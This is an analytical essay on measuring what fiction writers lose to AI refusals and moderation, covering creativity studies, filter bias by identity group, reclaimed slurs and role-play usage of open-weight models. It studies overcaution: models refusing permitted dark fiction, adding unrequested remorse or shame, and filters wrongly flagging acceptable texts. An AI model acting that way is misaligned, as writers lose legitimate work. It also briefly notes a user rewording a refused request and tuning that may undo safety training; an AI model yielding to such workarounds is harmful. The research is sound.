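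Researchers could measure how much writers lose by recruiting a random sample of people who use chatbots for fiction. Each would note what they wanted before sending a prompt, and a week later record whether they had used the reply, written the scene themselves or dropped it. If 30 out of 1,000 dropped at least one scene after a refusal, the estimate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. The study would not show whether those scenes would have been good.

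## What do expert readers miss when they judge machine fiction?

Researchers usually recruit people with training in writing or publishing to judge whether a scene is good. In a blind comparison, each judge reads two texts without knowing who or what wrote them and picks the better one. With a rubric, the judge answers fixed questions about one text, such as whether the ending feels earned. In consensual assessment, a method from creativity research, several people who know the field rate the work independently, without fixed criteria, and their combined ratings serve as the measure of its creativity.

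These methods can measure the quality of a finished text, but they are less useful for measuring the expression lost to harm policies, because judges see only what the researchers give them.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) combines a rubric with consensual assessment. It starts from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which scores people on how many ideas they have (fluency) and how varied (flexibility), unusual (originality) and detailed (elaboration) those ideas are. Eight writers and writing teachers suggested 126 ways to look for these qualities in fiction. The researchers condensed these into 14 yes-or-no questions, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

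They then took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and summarized each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. With the originals, that made 48 stories, averaging 1,400 words. Ten new judges, including professors, literary agents and fiction writers, read them without the authors' names. Three judges answered all 14 questions about each story.

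| Share of "yes" answers | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 questions | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Is the ending natural and earned? | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Are there diverse perspectives, and are unlikeable characters convincing? | 72.2% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% |

These scores come from models now several generations old. The judges' explanations are still interesting because the judges failed some endings for being moralistic or unrealistically happy. The graduate students who wrote with GPT-3.5 similarly complained of stories that ended with a lesson. But the models also did badly on pacing and metaphor, which no harm policy restricts, and there was no base model for comparison.

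The rubric's question about unlikeable characters can penalize the wrong thing because it also covers diverse perspectives, and the novelist's chapter deliberately has only one. A judge could find the husband entirely convincing and still answer "no", then answer "yes" for a softened version in which his wife gets to reply. *Art or Artifice?* acknowledges that the question may disadvantage stories with a single viewpoint.

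### When the model has studied the author

In a later experiment, prompted models still did badly with trained readers, but the result reversed when the researchers changed the models' training. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, almost all students or graduates of leading US creative writing programs, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a description of what the passage should contain.

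The researchers then fine-tuned 30 separate copies of GPT-4o, training each one further on the works of a different living author. Each model wrote one passage in its author's style.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human passages with AI passages without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer in style. No writer judged their own work.

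| Share of choices that favored the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, author-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, author-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, and the percentages for prompted models are converted from those. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that in the same experiment, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted. This figure is higher because it counts majority verdicts from panels of three. If each judge independently picks the human passage 73.5% of the time, at least two out of three will pick it about 83% of the time, so the two papers agree.

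The reversal suggests that prompting alone hadn't fully shown what GPT-4o could write. One of the 30 authors was Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is often obscene. When prompted to imitate him, GPT-4o wrote what Chakrabarty and colleagues call "rather safe and somewhat polite text", which they attribute to the guardrails added in training. After tuning, its vocabulary became ribald and profane. But they were commenting on one example and didn't test their explanation. Tuning teaches a model how an author writes and may also undo some of its safety training, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

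Part of the improvement was unrelated to obscenity. Before tuning, trained readers tended to reject passages that detection software flagged as machine-like, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency. After tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. The result depends on only 30 tuned passages, so its basis is narrower than the number of judges suggests. The human writers were also at a possible disadvantage because they were imitating other authors, which may not be what they do best.

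More recent comparisons have used different kinds of judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people rate 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 by five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reddit stories are an easier standard to match than stories in *The New Yorker*. In a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI.

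### Stories that never reach the judges

A refusal gives judges nothing to read, so researchers have to decide what to do with it, and they can easily leave it out of the results by accident. In the author-style experiment, the researchers occasionally had a tuned model try again when a passage left out required content or copied the original. They had good reasons, but a refusal handled the same way would not show up in the scores.

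In an invented example, a cautious model receives 100 prompts, refuses the 20 darkest and writes the other 80 stories, which judges rate 8 out of 10 on average. A willing model writes all 100 stories, averaging 8 on the same 80 prompts and 6 on the 20 dark ones.

| Treatment of refusals | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Count each as 0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
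| Count each as 5, the score of what the writer could do alone | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Scores that leave out refusals measure how well a model writes when it does write. That is what an author of gentle village mysteries wants to know if her prompts never trigger a refusal. But the top row is still a misleading comparison, because the two models did equally well on the 80 prompts they both answered, and the cautious model leads only because it skipped the hard ones. A fair comparison of skill would use only the prompts that both models answered.

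Counting refusals as zero measures how much good fiction a writer would get from the whole list of prompts, which is closer to expressive cost. But it scores a refusal the same as the worst possible story, and a writer may prefer a quick refusal to a long, useless chapter. She may also have another model, or time to write the scene herself. The last row allows for these alternatives, though the right score for her own attempt will vary from writer to writer.

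None of the three averages shows whether the refusals were justified. If five of the 20 dark prompts were really attempts to get instructions for a weapon, scoring those refusals as zero would penalize the model for following a sensible policy. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by publishing the refusal rate next to the average score and sorting the refused prompts into those the policy permits and those it doesn't.

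### Prompts the models never receive

Researchers can also exclude the requests that harm policies are most likely to affect by screening their prompts for safety, perhaps to protect the judges from disturbing material. Even without screening, they may choose mild subjects. The contests in which base models wrote more original poems than aligned ones were about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

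The author-style experiment included dark material. A prompt based on a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh asked for a narrator who repeatedly watches footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower on September 11 and admires her beauty and courage. All three prompted models produced a passage for every author, so a serious literary frame was apparently enough to avoid a refusal in these cases. But the prompts came from published books by acclaimed authors, and an unknown writer's request might look less respectable.

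### Judges who don't know the request

Judges who compared the quality of two passages saw only the passages, so they couldn't tell whether either had been softened. A beautifully written moment of remorse from the husband would have looked to them like a good ending.

The style comparison is a better model for a test of softening because judges had the author's own passage beside the two imitations and could notice when an imitation was too polite. New fiction has no original to compare against, so judges would need the writer's request and, ideally, a list of what she considers essential.

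### One short piece at a time

A judge who reads one story by a model can't tell whether its other stories are the same. In *Art or Artifice?*, judges read an average of about 14 stories each, most of them by models. Some noticed that wording such as "inky sky" and "tendrils" kept recurring. They could mention this in an optional comment, but none of the 14 questions covered it. The author-tuned models wrote only one passage each, so even an attentive judge could not have learned whether a second would be different.

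Readers who judge short pieces also miss problems that take time to develop. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that 450 words are enough to judge voice and style but may not reflect plot, character development or structure. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical inconsistencies in the tuned passages before anyone judged them. A novelist would have to find such inconsistencies herself over hundreds of pages. The husband repents only in the last paragraph of his chapter, so a 450-word excerpt from the middle would show nothing wrong.

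### Whose taste counts?

The 28 trained writers all lived in the United States and were 25 to 35 years old, and many had studied in similar programs. They agreed moderately well about quality, with scores of 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for tuned ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. General readers hardly agreed, at 0.08 and 0.12. These scores can't show whether the experts are better at recognizing good writing or learned the same preferences from similar teachers. *Art or Artifice?* acknowledges that its panel may favor Western "highbrow" fiction. *CLIN* (2026) applies a similar kind of evaluation to Persian literary texts.

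In their written reasons, general readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images served the passage. But experts could also favor smooth prose. One writer, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more unusual one.

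This disagreement affects how large the expressive cost appears to be. If prompted models write politely because of safety training, the trained writers' choices suggest a substantial loss, while the general readers' slight preference for the polite version suggests none. A publisher might reasonably give more weight to the general readers. But if a writer asked for something harsher, the model failed to do what she wanted, whichever version either group prefers on average.

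Averages can also hide the response that a disturbing story is meant to produce. A chapter with scores of 10, 8 and 3 has the same average as one with three 7s. The husband's chapter might well divide a panel, because one judge could admire it while another couldn't stand his company. A developer who trains a model to raise the average has no reason to prefer that chapter to one that everybody finds fairly good. Reporting the spread of scores as well as the average would at least show the difference.

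### Models as judges

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. In the Torrance-based study, evaluating one story took a judge about half an hour and cost $20. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as judges, but the results for fiction have been poor so far.

In 2023, *Art or Artifice?* put the same 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Their agreement with the experts was close to chance, and GPT-4 had the highest average agreement score, at 0.035. A newer test by Tutone and colleagues also found serious problems. They had one large open model score their 200 stories on 11 qualities without telling it who wrote them. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities, whereas the people in the study had seen little difference between the human and AI stories.

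A judge that gives every AI story full marks can't measure softening, because it would score the versions with and without the remorseful husband the same. The model's scores varied more on the human stories, but still agreed only weakly with people's. The rank correlation was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity, and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is mostly a matter of detail.

The same judge seemed to favor predictable writing. It tended to give lower scores for originality and novelty to texts it found harder to predict, though we would expect the reverse. People also slightly preferred predictable text, especially when they rated how effective a story was. The study didn't measure pleasantness, so it can't show whether the judge would also favor kinder characters or happier endings.

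Other model judges err in the opposite direction and are far too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model had to keep pieces of creative writing that it rated as both logical and original. It kept only 3 of the 150 pieces (2%) that the test counted as creative. Results from a model judge are therefore hard to interpret unless people have scored some of the same stories.

Removing the author's name may not make an AI judge blind to the source. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can recognize AI prose about as well as specialized detectors and can often name the company behind it. A judge with this ability could favor familiar machine prose even without a label, though the ability alone doesn't show that it does.

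### A test that could isolate the cost

A better experiment would compare two copies of the same base model. The first would get the usual training, including its safety examples. For the second, the developers would replace those examples with an equal number of harmless ones and remove any reward for safety, keeping everything else the same. An uncensored model from the internet would be a poor substitute for the second copy, because the changes that stop it from refusing may also affect how well it writes.

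Professional writers would supply 200 prompts in pairs. One prompt in each pair would involve dark material that the written policy permits, such as the husband's monologue. The other would require similar skill on a harmless subject. The husband's counterpart could be a man who believes he is a marvelous cook and never notices what his guests do with the food. Both narrators must be funny, mistaken and sure of themselves. For each prompt, the writer would list in advance what the story must keep, such as a narrator who never regrets anything and whom no one corrects.

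Both versions would answer each prompt five times. The researchers would record every refusal without retrying and use all five answers to measure diversity. For each version, they would send one randomly chosen complete story per prompt to three judges who had agreed to read disturbing fiction. The panel should include people from different literary traditions and regular readers of the genre. Each judge would rate the story's quality before seeing the request, so that a missing element couldn't influence the rating, and then check the story against the writer's list.

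The quality comparison would use only prompts that both versions answered. Suppose the version without safety training averages 6.8 on the dark prompts and 7.6 on the harmless ones, while the safety-trained version averages 5.5 and 7.5. Safety training lowers scores by 1.3 points on the dark prompts and 0.1 on the harmless ones, so the loss specific to dark material is 1.2 points. Refusals and missing elements would appear as separate figures. If the safety-trained version refused 12 more dark prompts out of 100 and gave the narrator unwanted remorse in 30 more of its stories, readers could see each loss without accepting a formula for combining them.

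At $20 per reading, 400 stories with three judges each would cost about $24,000 to evaluate. Training the two models would probably be harder, since few organizations have both the full training data and the computers to repeat the process. The version without safety training might also answer dangerous requests, so the developers would need to keep it private. The result would cover only the effects of training. To include the effects of a finished product's input and output filters, the researchers would have to run the same prompts through that product and count how many returned no story.

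## Whose stories are refused or flattened most?

A filter that wrongly blocks 3% of all stories might block 1% of the stories about one group of people and 10% of those about another. To find such differences, researchers have to sort texts by the group they are about, or ask writers from a particular group what happened to their requests.

### Film plots as test material

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) sorted more than 500,000 texts by identity group and ran them through five moderation systems. The five were OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard, a moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude, Google's text moderation service, and Perspective, an online comment screening tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. OpenAI also uses its service to filter its own chatbots' output.

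Most of the texts are online comments and social media posts. To get closer to fiction, the team added plot summaries of popular films and first-season TV episodes, all in English and released in the United States. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode TV-14 or lower. AI companies generally require users to be at least 13, so flagging one of these summaries is a mistake by ordinary American standards. But summaries are milder than scripts, so a filter that passes a summary might still block a scene from the script.

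For each of nine identity groups, the researchers calculated the share of acceptable texts about that group that a system wrongly flagged, then divided it by the share wrongly flagged in the whole dataset. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 acceptable summaries, or 5%. If 1,000 of those summaries are about disabled characters and the filter flags 100 of them, or 10%, the ratio is 2.

Because the whole dataset includes the group itself, the ratio makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the example, the filter flagged 400 of the other 9,000 summaries, or 4.4%, so it was 2.25 times as likely to flag a summary about disabled characters as any other. A high overall rate also limits how large the ratio can be. Anthropic's system wrongly flagged about 60% of the acceptable comments and posts, and no group's rate can be higher than 100%, so no ratio there could be higher than about 1.7.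 A low ratio may only mean that a filter wrongly flags every group's content at a similarly high rate.

### Which groups fared worst

The systems made far fewer mistakes on a second collection, which combined the film and TV summaries with a set of longer test texts from OpenAI. OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable texts there, Llama Guard 6% and Anthropic's 8%. Across the whole study, most systems flagged at least one group at two or three times their overall rate. A filter with a 3% error rate blocks about one acceptable story in 33, and at double that rate it blocks about one in 17.

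Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 24.7% of the texts about men in the second collection, about three times its overall rate. But about half of the texts labeled as being about men came from OpenAI's test set, where a text got that label if it contained a word such as "man" or "son". The result is therefore weak evidence about stories with male heroes.

Proebsting and colleagues also estimated how much each identity label changed the odds of a wrongful flag, holding constant the text's length, its other labels, whether it contained a slur, and which collection it came from. The table shows their results for three systems, converted to odds multipliers, where 1 means no effect.

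| Text about | Anthropic | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Texts about non-Christian religions fared worst in all three systems, and the other two also scored them too high. But the filters did not always treat marginalized groups worse. All three systems were harder on texts about white people than on texts about non-white people, and two of them were slightly more lenient toward texts about disability.

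These multipliers mostly describe arguments in comment sections, because the second collection makes up only about 4% of the texts. Within that collection, texts about white and non-white people fared about equally, and whether gay or straight texts fared worse depended on the system. The comparison between gay and straight texts is also shaky because the team took its straight films from Wikipedia's list of American romantic comedies, which probably contain fewer murders than the LGBT films, which span every genre.

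The systems also flagged different groups' texts for different reasons. They tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about both gay and straight people for sexual content. Google's system flagged many texts about disability under "Health", but that label describes a subject, arguably correctly, and would suppress a story only if an app's developer chose to block everything about health.

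The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged texts per system from the second collection to see what they had in common. Of these 250 texts, 126 contained violence, such as shootings in a TV plot, and only 20 contained biased remarks about a group. Another 77 fit none of the researchers' categories, and many of these looked harmless, particularly the ones from Llama Guard. If films about one religion are more often about war, a filter that flags violence will block more of them even if religion has no effect on its decisions. The film data can't show whether the filters respond to religion or to violence.

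### Words that belong to a community

Some fiction needs words that a filter is meant to catch, such as reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves with affection or pride. A novel about two Black cousins might use the n-word on every page without a hostile line in it.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied how people in these communities read such language. "IYKYK" means "if you know, you know". They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word, and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community judged whether the use of the slur was reclaimed, assuming the writer belonged to that community. Just under half of the posts came directly from Twitter, and the rest came from existing datasets of hateful or toxic language.

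In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then used the 300 posts to test eight AI systems, with Perspective as an older point of comparison. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were built for moderation. Each had to judge whether the slur in a post was reclaimed or derogatory. Three of the moderation systems don't answer such questions directly, so the researchers counted a flag from one of them as an answer of "derogatory".

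The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 for agreement with the community's majority verdicts, where 0 is chance level. They did best on the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually, and worst on the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than nearly all of the systems. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot, so a tweet on its own is an unusual input, but a filter that treats every use of a word as an attack would not help a novelist.

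The poor scores on the n-word are partly due to unreliable labels. The labelers hardly agreed with each other about those posts. Their agreement was only 0.06 on a similar scale, compared with 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only six people labeled the n-word posts, and a different six might have produced different majorities. A model can't closely match a community's view if its members don't share one. This makes it hard to say how much worse the systems are at understanding Black speech, but it doesn't excuse WildGuard, which flagged many posts that the labelers accepted.

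An obvious remedy is to explain reclaimed language in the prompt. When Chance and Chang tried this, agreement with the labelers improved for four systems but worsened for Llama 3 and another general-purpose model. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't use the explanations because the test had no way to change their built-in rules.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. The models used the prompt's vocabulary regardless of which label they chose.

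None of these posts is fiction, so applying the results to stories is an inference. In some ways a story should be easier to judge, since it shows who is speaking, who is listening and how the listener responds. But a filter that reacts to the word itself will find it far more often in a chapter than in a tweet. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that the choice of system largely determined what counted as hate speech, so one writing app might accept dialogue that another rejects.

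### Shame nobody asked for

Filters can only block or pass a text. To learn how models flatten stories about a particular group, researchers need to look at what the models write.

In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in 2024. The artists, who included poets and fiction writers, used the models as they liked for five weeks and discussed the results in weekly workshops. The researchers also read the artists' 142 conversations with GPT-4.

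One artist trying to write homoerotic poetry with GPT-4 thought it sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, the model refused. He later tried to get around the restriction by asking for a poem in the style of W. H. Auden, a gay poet. Another artist asked for queer poetry and got lines about "hidden love" and love not being a crime. She asked for the same poem without shame and, when the shame was still there, asked for it without moral judgment.

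The second artist's experience is better evidence of unequal treatment. OpenAI restricts erotica for everyone, so a straight poet who asked for an explicit poem might have got the same refusal, and the study had no straight poets for comparison. But a poem about a man and a woman rarely needs a line insisting that their love isn't a crime. No harm policy requires that line, and it more likely comes from the training text, since many older poems about gay love were written when it was a crime. As with the husband's unwanted remorse, the model has added a feeling that the writer then has to remove.

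The artists also found that GPT-4 made angry writing nicer. Two of them used it to help write critical letters to artists whose work had been used to train AI, and both thought it made the letters too warm. This softening has nothing to do with being queer, but it matters more to someone writing about her anger at how people have treated her.

Most of the 13 people who gave these accounts were more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art. Some found GPT-4 helpful, including a fan fiction writer who used it to polish her prose. The study reports a refusal rate only for images. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts, or 19%. Prompts with the word "female" were more likely to fail, and those with "male" were more likely to succeed. Taylor and colleagues didn't calculate a rate for GPT-4 because its refusals are more varied and harder to detect.

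A group's stories can also disappear without any refusal. Proebsting and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation in which Tarleton Gillespie asked four AI systems for short love stories, and nearly every couple was straight. A writer can ask for a love story about two women, but people who leave the choice to the model will almost never get one.

### Three causes with different remedies

Unequal results can come from filters that react to identity words, training text that contains too little of a group's writing, or preference training by people with similar tastes. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it matters which one is responsible.

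The evidence is strongest for filters. One dataset in the study by Proebsting and colleagues consists of phrases that are identical except for the identity word, such as "hug gay" and "hug male", so differences in plot can't explain differences in how often they are flagged. OpenAI's system wrongly flagged the phrases about LGBT people at 3.59 times its average rate for the dataset, and those about straight people at 1.83 times. It made no mistakes for most other groups, probably because OpenAI had trained it on phrases of this kind.

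That success didn't carry over to longer texts. On the short phrases, OpenAI's system flagged non-Christian religions at only a tenth of its average rate, but in the full collection, a non-Christian label tripled the odds of a wrongful flag. Teaching a filter that the word "Muslim" is harmless apparently isn't enough to prevent wrongful flags when the word appears in an argument or a story.

Researchers could adapt the phrase test to fiction by sending a filter two versions of the husband's chapter that differ only in whether he goes to church or to a mosque. If the filter blocked only the mosque version across a few hundred such pairs, the character's religious identity would be the cause.

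Thin training data is harder to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues cite research on a popular training dataset, which found that the developers' filter for unsuitable pages had removed a disproportionate share of documents in African American English or about LGBTQ+ identities. Relaxing a model's rules later won't supply the missing examples.

The explanations that Chance and Chang collected are consistent with this. When models called a use of the f-word reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted. For the n-word, they wrote vaguely about "communities" and "empowerment", and rarely mentioned Black people until the longer prompt referred to in-group use. The explanations alone don't show whether the models were trained on less text about how Black speakers use the word, or were trained on plenty and learned to avoid the subject.

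Preference training could flatten a group's stories even if the raters have no prejudice against that group. Suppose 100 people compare two versions of a folktale, one with its traditional brutal punishment and one with a gentler ending. Ninety of them don't know the tradition, and 54 of these prefer the gentler version. Of the ten who grew up with the tale, nine prefer the original. The gentler ending still wins 55 to 45, so training makes the model more likely to write it.

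There is some evidence that such panels are narrow. Chance and colleagues cite research on labeling tasks in general, which found that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated annotators. None of these studies traced a flattened story back to the people who rated it. Doing so would require training the same model with two different groups of raters.

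### Genres from other traditions

The film study covers only English-language titles released in the United States and uses American age ratings to judge what is acceptable. The queer artists all lived in the United States too. These studies therefore can't show how models treat genres from elsewhere or requests in other languages.

Models seem likely to refuse or flatten several well-known genres because the ordinary subject matter of these genres resembles what filters are designed to detect. Danmei is Chinese fiction about romance between men, often with explicit scenes. Narcocorridos are Mexican ballads about drug traffickers and often celebrate them. Drill is a style of rap in which performers describe gang violence and taunt their rivals. Traditional tales in many cultures include mutilation or murder, sometimes of children.

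To show that a model treats narcocorridos unequally, researchers would need to compare them with a familiar genre that has similar content, such as ballads about American bank robbers. Otherwise, the model might simply be refusing any song that glorifies crime. Researchers could compare danmei with equally explicit straight romance, and drill with old murder ballads. If a model refused 30 of 200 requests for narcocorridos and 10 of 200 for bank-robber ballads, it would be refusing narcocorridos three times as often (15% versus 5%). Researchers would also need to send every request in both English and the genre's own language, since a model may refuse more in one language than in another regardless of genre.

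Refusals would still be only part of the result. A model might agree to write a narcocorrido and then end it with a warning against drugs. Someone who had never heard a narcocorrido might think the warning was part of the form, so the judges would have to know the tradition.

A Native American artist in the study by Taylor and colleagues met this kind of drift in images when he asked DALL-E 3 for pictures in the style of Juan Quezada, a potter from his culture whose designs are highly asymmetrical. The model kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns, even after he asked for no pattern and no repetition. No safety rule forbids asymmetrical designs. The model seems to have had a strong default for how pottery looks, which his instructions couldn't override. This is one artist's experience with images, so it is only weak evidence about prose.

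### Protection and its price

Defenders of strict filters can point out that the filters often protect the same people whose stories they block. Black, gay and Muslim people are frequent targets of abuse, and letting every slur through would make abuse easier to produce. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to err on the side of caution, but they measured only wrongful flags, so their results can't show how much abuse the filters stop or how much more would get through if companies relaxed them.

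The test of reclaimed slurs is a small example of this trade-off. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. When they added a line to the policy allowing reclaimed language, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With those average drops, a reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would now pass at about 0.47, but a derogatory post that had scored 0.55 would also pass, at about 0.49.

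ShieldGemma's score for recognizing reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1, the largest improvement in the study. Chance and Chang attribute this improvement to generally lower scores rather than better understanding, and warn that the amended policy could miss more real abuse. They don't report how many abusive posts it let through, which a company would need to know to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

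Moderation systems can sometimes protect people better while also letting them write more freely. OpenAI's moderation service gave high scores for hate or harassment to many posts with reclaimed slurs, and scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the b-word. Accounting for context better could reduce both kinds of mistake. Perspective's results suggest that sustained effort can narrow the gaps between groups. Its developers had worked on this bias for years, and its worst ratio in the main comparison was 1.58, for comments and posts about LGBT people. It still did poorly on reclaimed slurs, and it is now being retired in favor of newer systems.

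Taylor and colleagues propose letting users opt in to lighter moderation, as some search engines and social networks do for sensitive material. This would help the poet who wanted explicit verse, but not the one who kept getting shame, because her problem was in the model rather than the filter. Someone who wanted a hundred racist messages to send to a neighbor could also opt in to a setting that allowed slurs. The service would still have to distinguish those messages from the cousins' dialogue, and most of the systems in the slur test did that little better than chance.

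## Does the use of uncensored models reveal creative demand?

Writers who want lighter moderation can switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or to an uncensored version of one. Switching is potentially better evidence of demand than complaining, because complaining about a refusal takes a minute, whereas leaving a good chatbot for a worse one is a real sacrifice. Economists call this *revealed preference*, meaning what people's choices, rather than their statements, show about what they value.

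Suppose the novelist leaves ChatGPT because it keeps giving the husband a conscience. She spends a weekend installing an uncensored model on her own computer, and it writes clumsier prose. If she accepts this only to escape refusals and softening, avoiding them must have mattered to her at least as much as the weekend and the better prose she gave up. It could have mattered much more, so her sacrifice gives only a lower bound on the expressive cost.

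### When a switch counts as evidence

The lower bound shrinks if the move has other benefits. Suppose, with invented amounts, that the clumsier prose is as bad for her as losing $20 a month and the set-up as bad as losing $10 a month, for a total of $30. She also saves a $12 monthly subscription and values keeping her draft private at $8 a month. Refusals then cost her at least $10 a month rather than $30. If she valued privacy at $20, the other benefits would total $32, and she might have moved even if no chatbot had ever refused her, so her choice would set no lower bound on the cost of refusals.

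A writer's switch to an uncensored model is evidence of an expressive cost only if she is also right about the refusals she would otherwise face. Someone who left ChatGPT in 2023 may be avoiding refusals that no longer happen. The writer also has to be using the new model for fiction that a sensible policy would allow. Someone who switches to write phishing emails reveals a preference too, but blocking those emails doesn't impose an expressive cost.

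We learn less about creative demand from writers who stay with ChatGPT than from those who switch to uncensored models. If a novelist knew all her options and stayed, we could infer that refusals were less of a burden to her than switching would be. But many writers have probably never heard of uncensored models or don't own a computer that can run one.

### Half of the open-weight tokens

The most cited usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) up to November 2025. By then, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Role-play, in which the user and the model act out a story as characters, made up about 52% of open-weight use, followed by programming at 15% to 20%.

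Role-players were also moving away from closed models, which people can use only through a company's service:

| Share of role-play tokens | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight models from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Chinese open-weight models | 8% | about 15% |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. According to a chart caption in the paper, however, Chinese and other open-weight models split role-play about evenly.

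If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens but 58% of role-play, then role-play made up roughly half of open-weight models' tokens and a fifth of closed models' tokens. These figures are rounded and come from slightly different weeks, but the gap is large, so role-players do seem to prefer open-weight models more than other users do.

Aubakirova and colleagues think a likely reason is that content filters restrict these models less. They saw no prompts or replies and didn't ask users for their reasons, so this is a guess. Two of the five authors work at the investment firm a16z, whose page about the study lists the dominance of role-play as an open question.

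The other three work for OpenRouter, which charges a fee when customers buy credit. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates the company's revenue from its July 2026 figures. OpenRouter benefits if customers believe they need many models, and the paper concludes that no single model or provider is best for everything. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's explanations, but not to doubt its token counts.

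### What the role-play label covers

OpenRouter labeled a random sample of about 0.25% of requests. The sample included only requests from users who had agreed to share data for a discount. A Google text classifier produced subject labels from up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, or roughly 170 words, and the researchers grouped these labels into categories.

The discount may have attracted hobbyists on a budget, which would inflate the share of role-play. But people with embarrassing or very personal stories may have kept their data private, which would reduce that share. The size of either effect is unknown. The short excerpt is also a problem because a story can become explicit well after the first 170 words.

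Across all models, open and closed, nearly 60% of role-play tokens concerned role-playing games, 15.6% were about resources for writers, and 15.4% were adult content. The paper's list of labels puts adult content under role-play, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues makes it a separate category. If adult content also made up 15.4% of role-play tokens on open-weight models, excluding it would lower role-play from 52% of their tokens to about 44%.

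Adult content can still be creative. Romance writers need sex scenes, and the poet who found GPT-4 too closeted wanted explicit verse. But the label doesn't distinguish a love scene in a novel from a chat that someone uses as pornography. Many of the games may be equally hard to interpret, since a player who wants to slay a dragon has little reason to avoid a mainstream chatbot.

Literature and creative writing are a separate category. The classifier would probably have put the novelist's chapter there, so she might not be part of the 52%.

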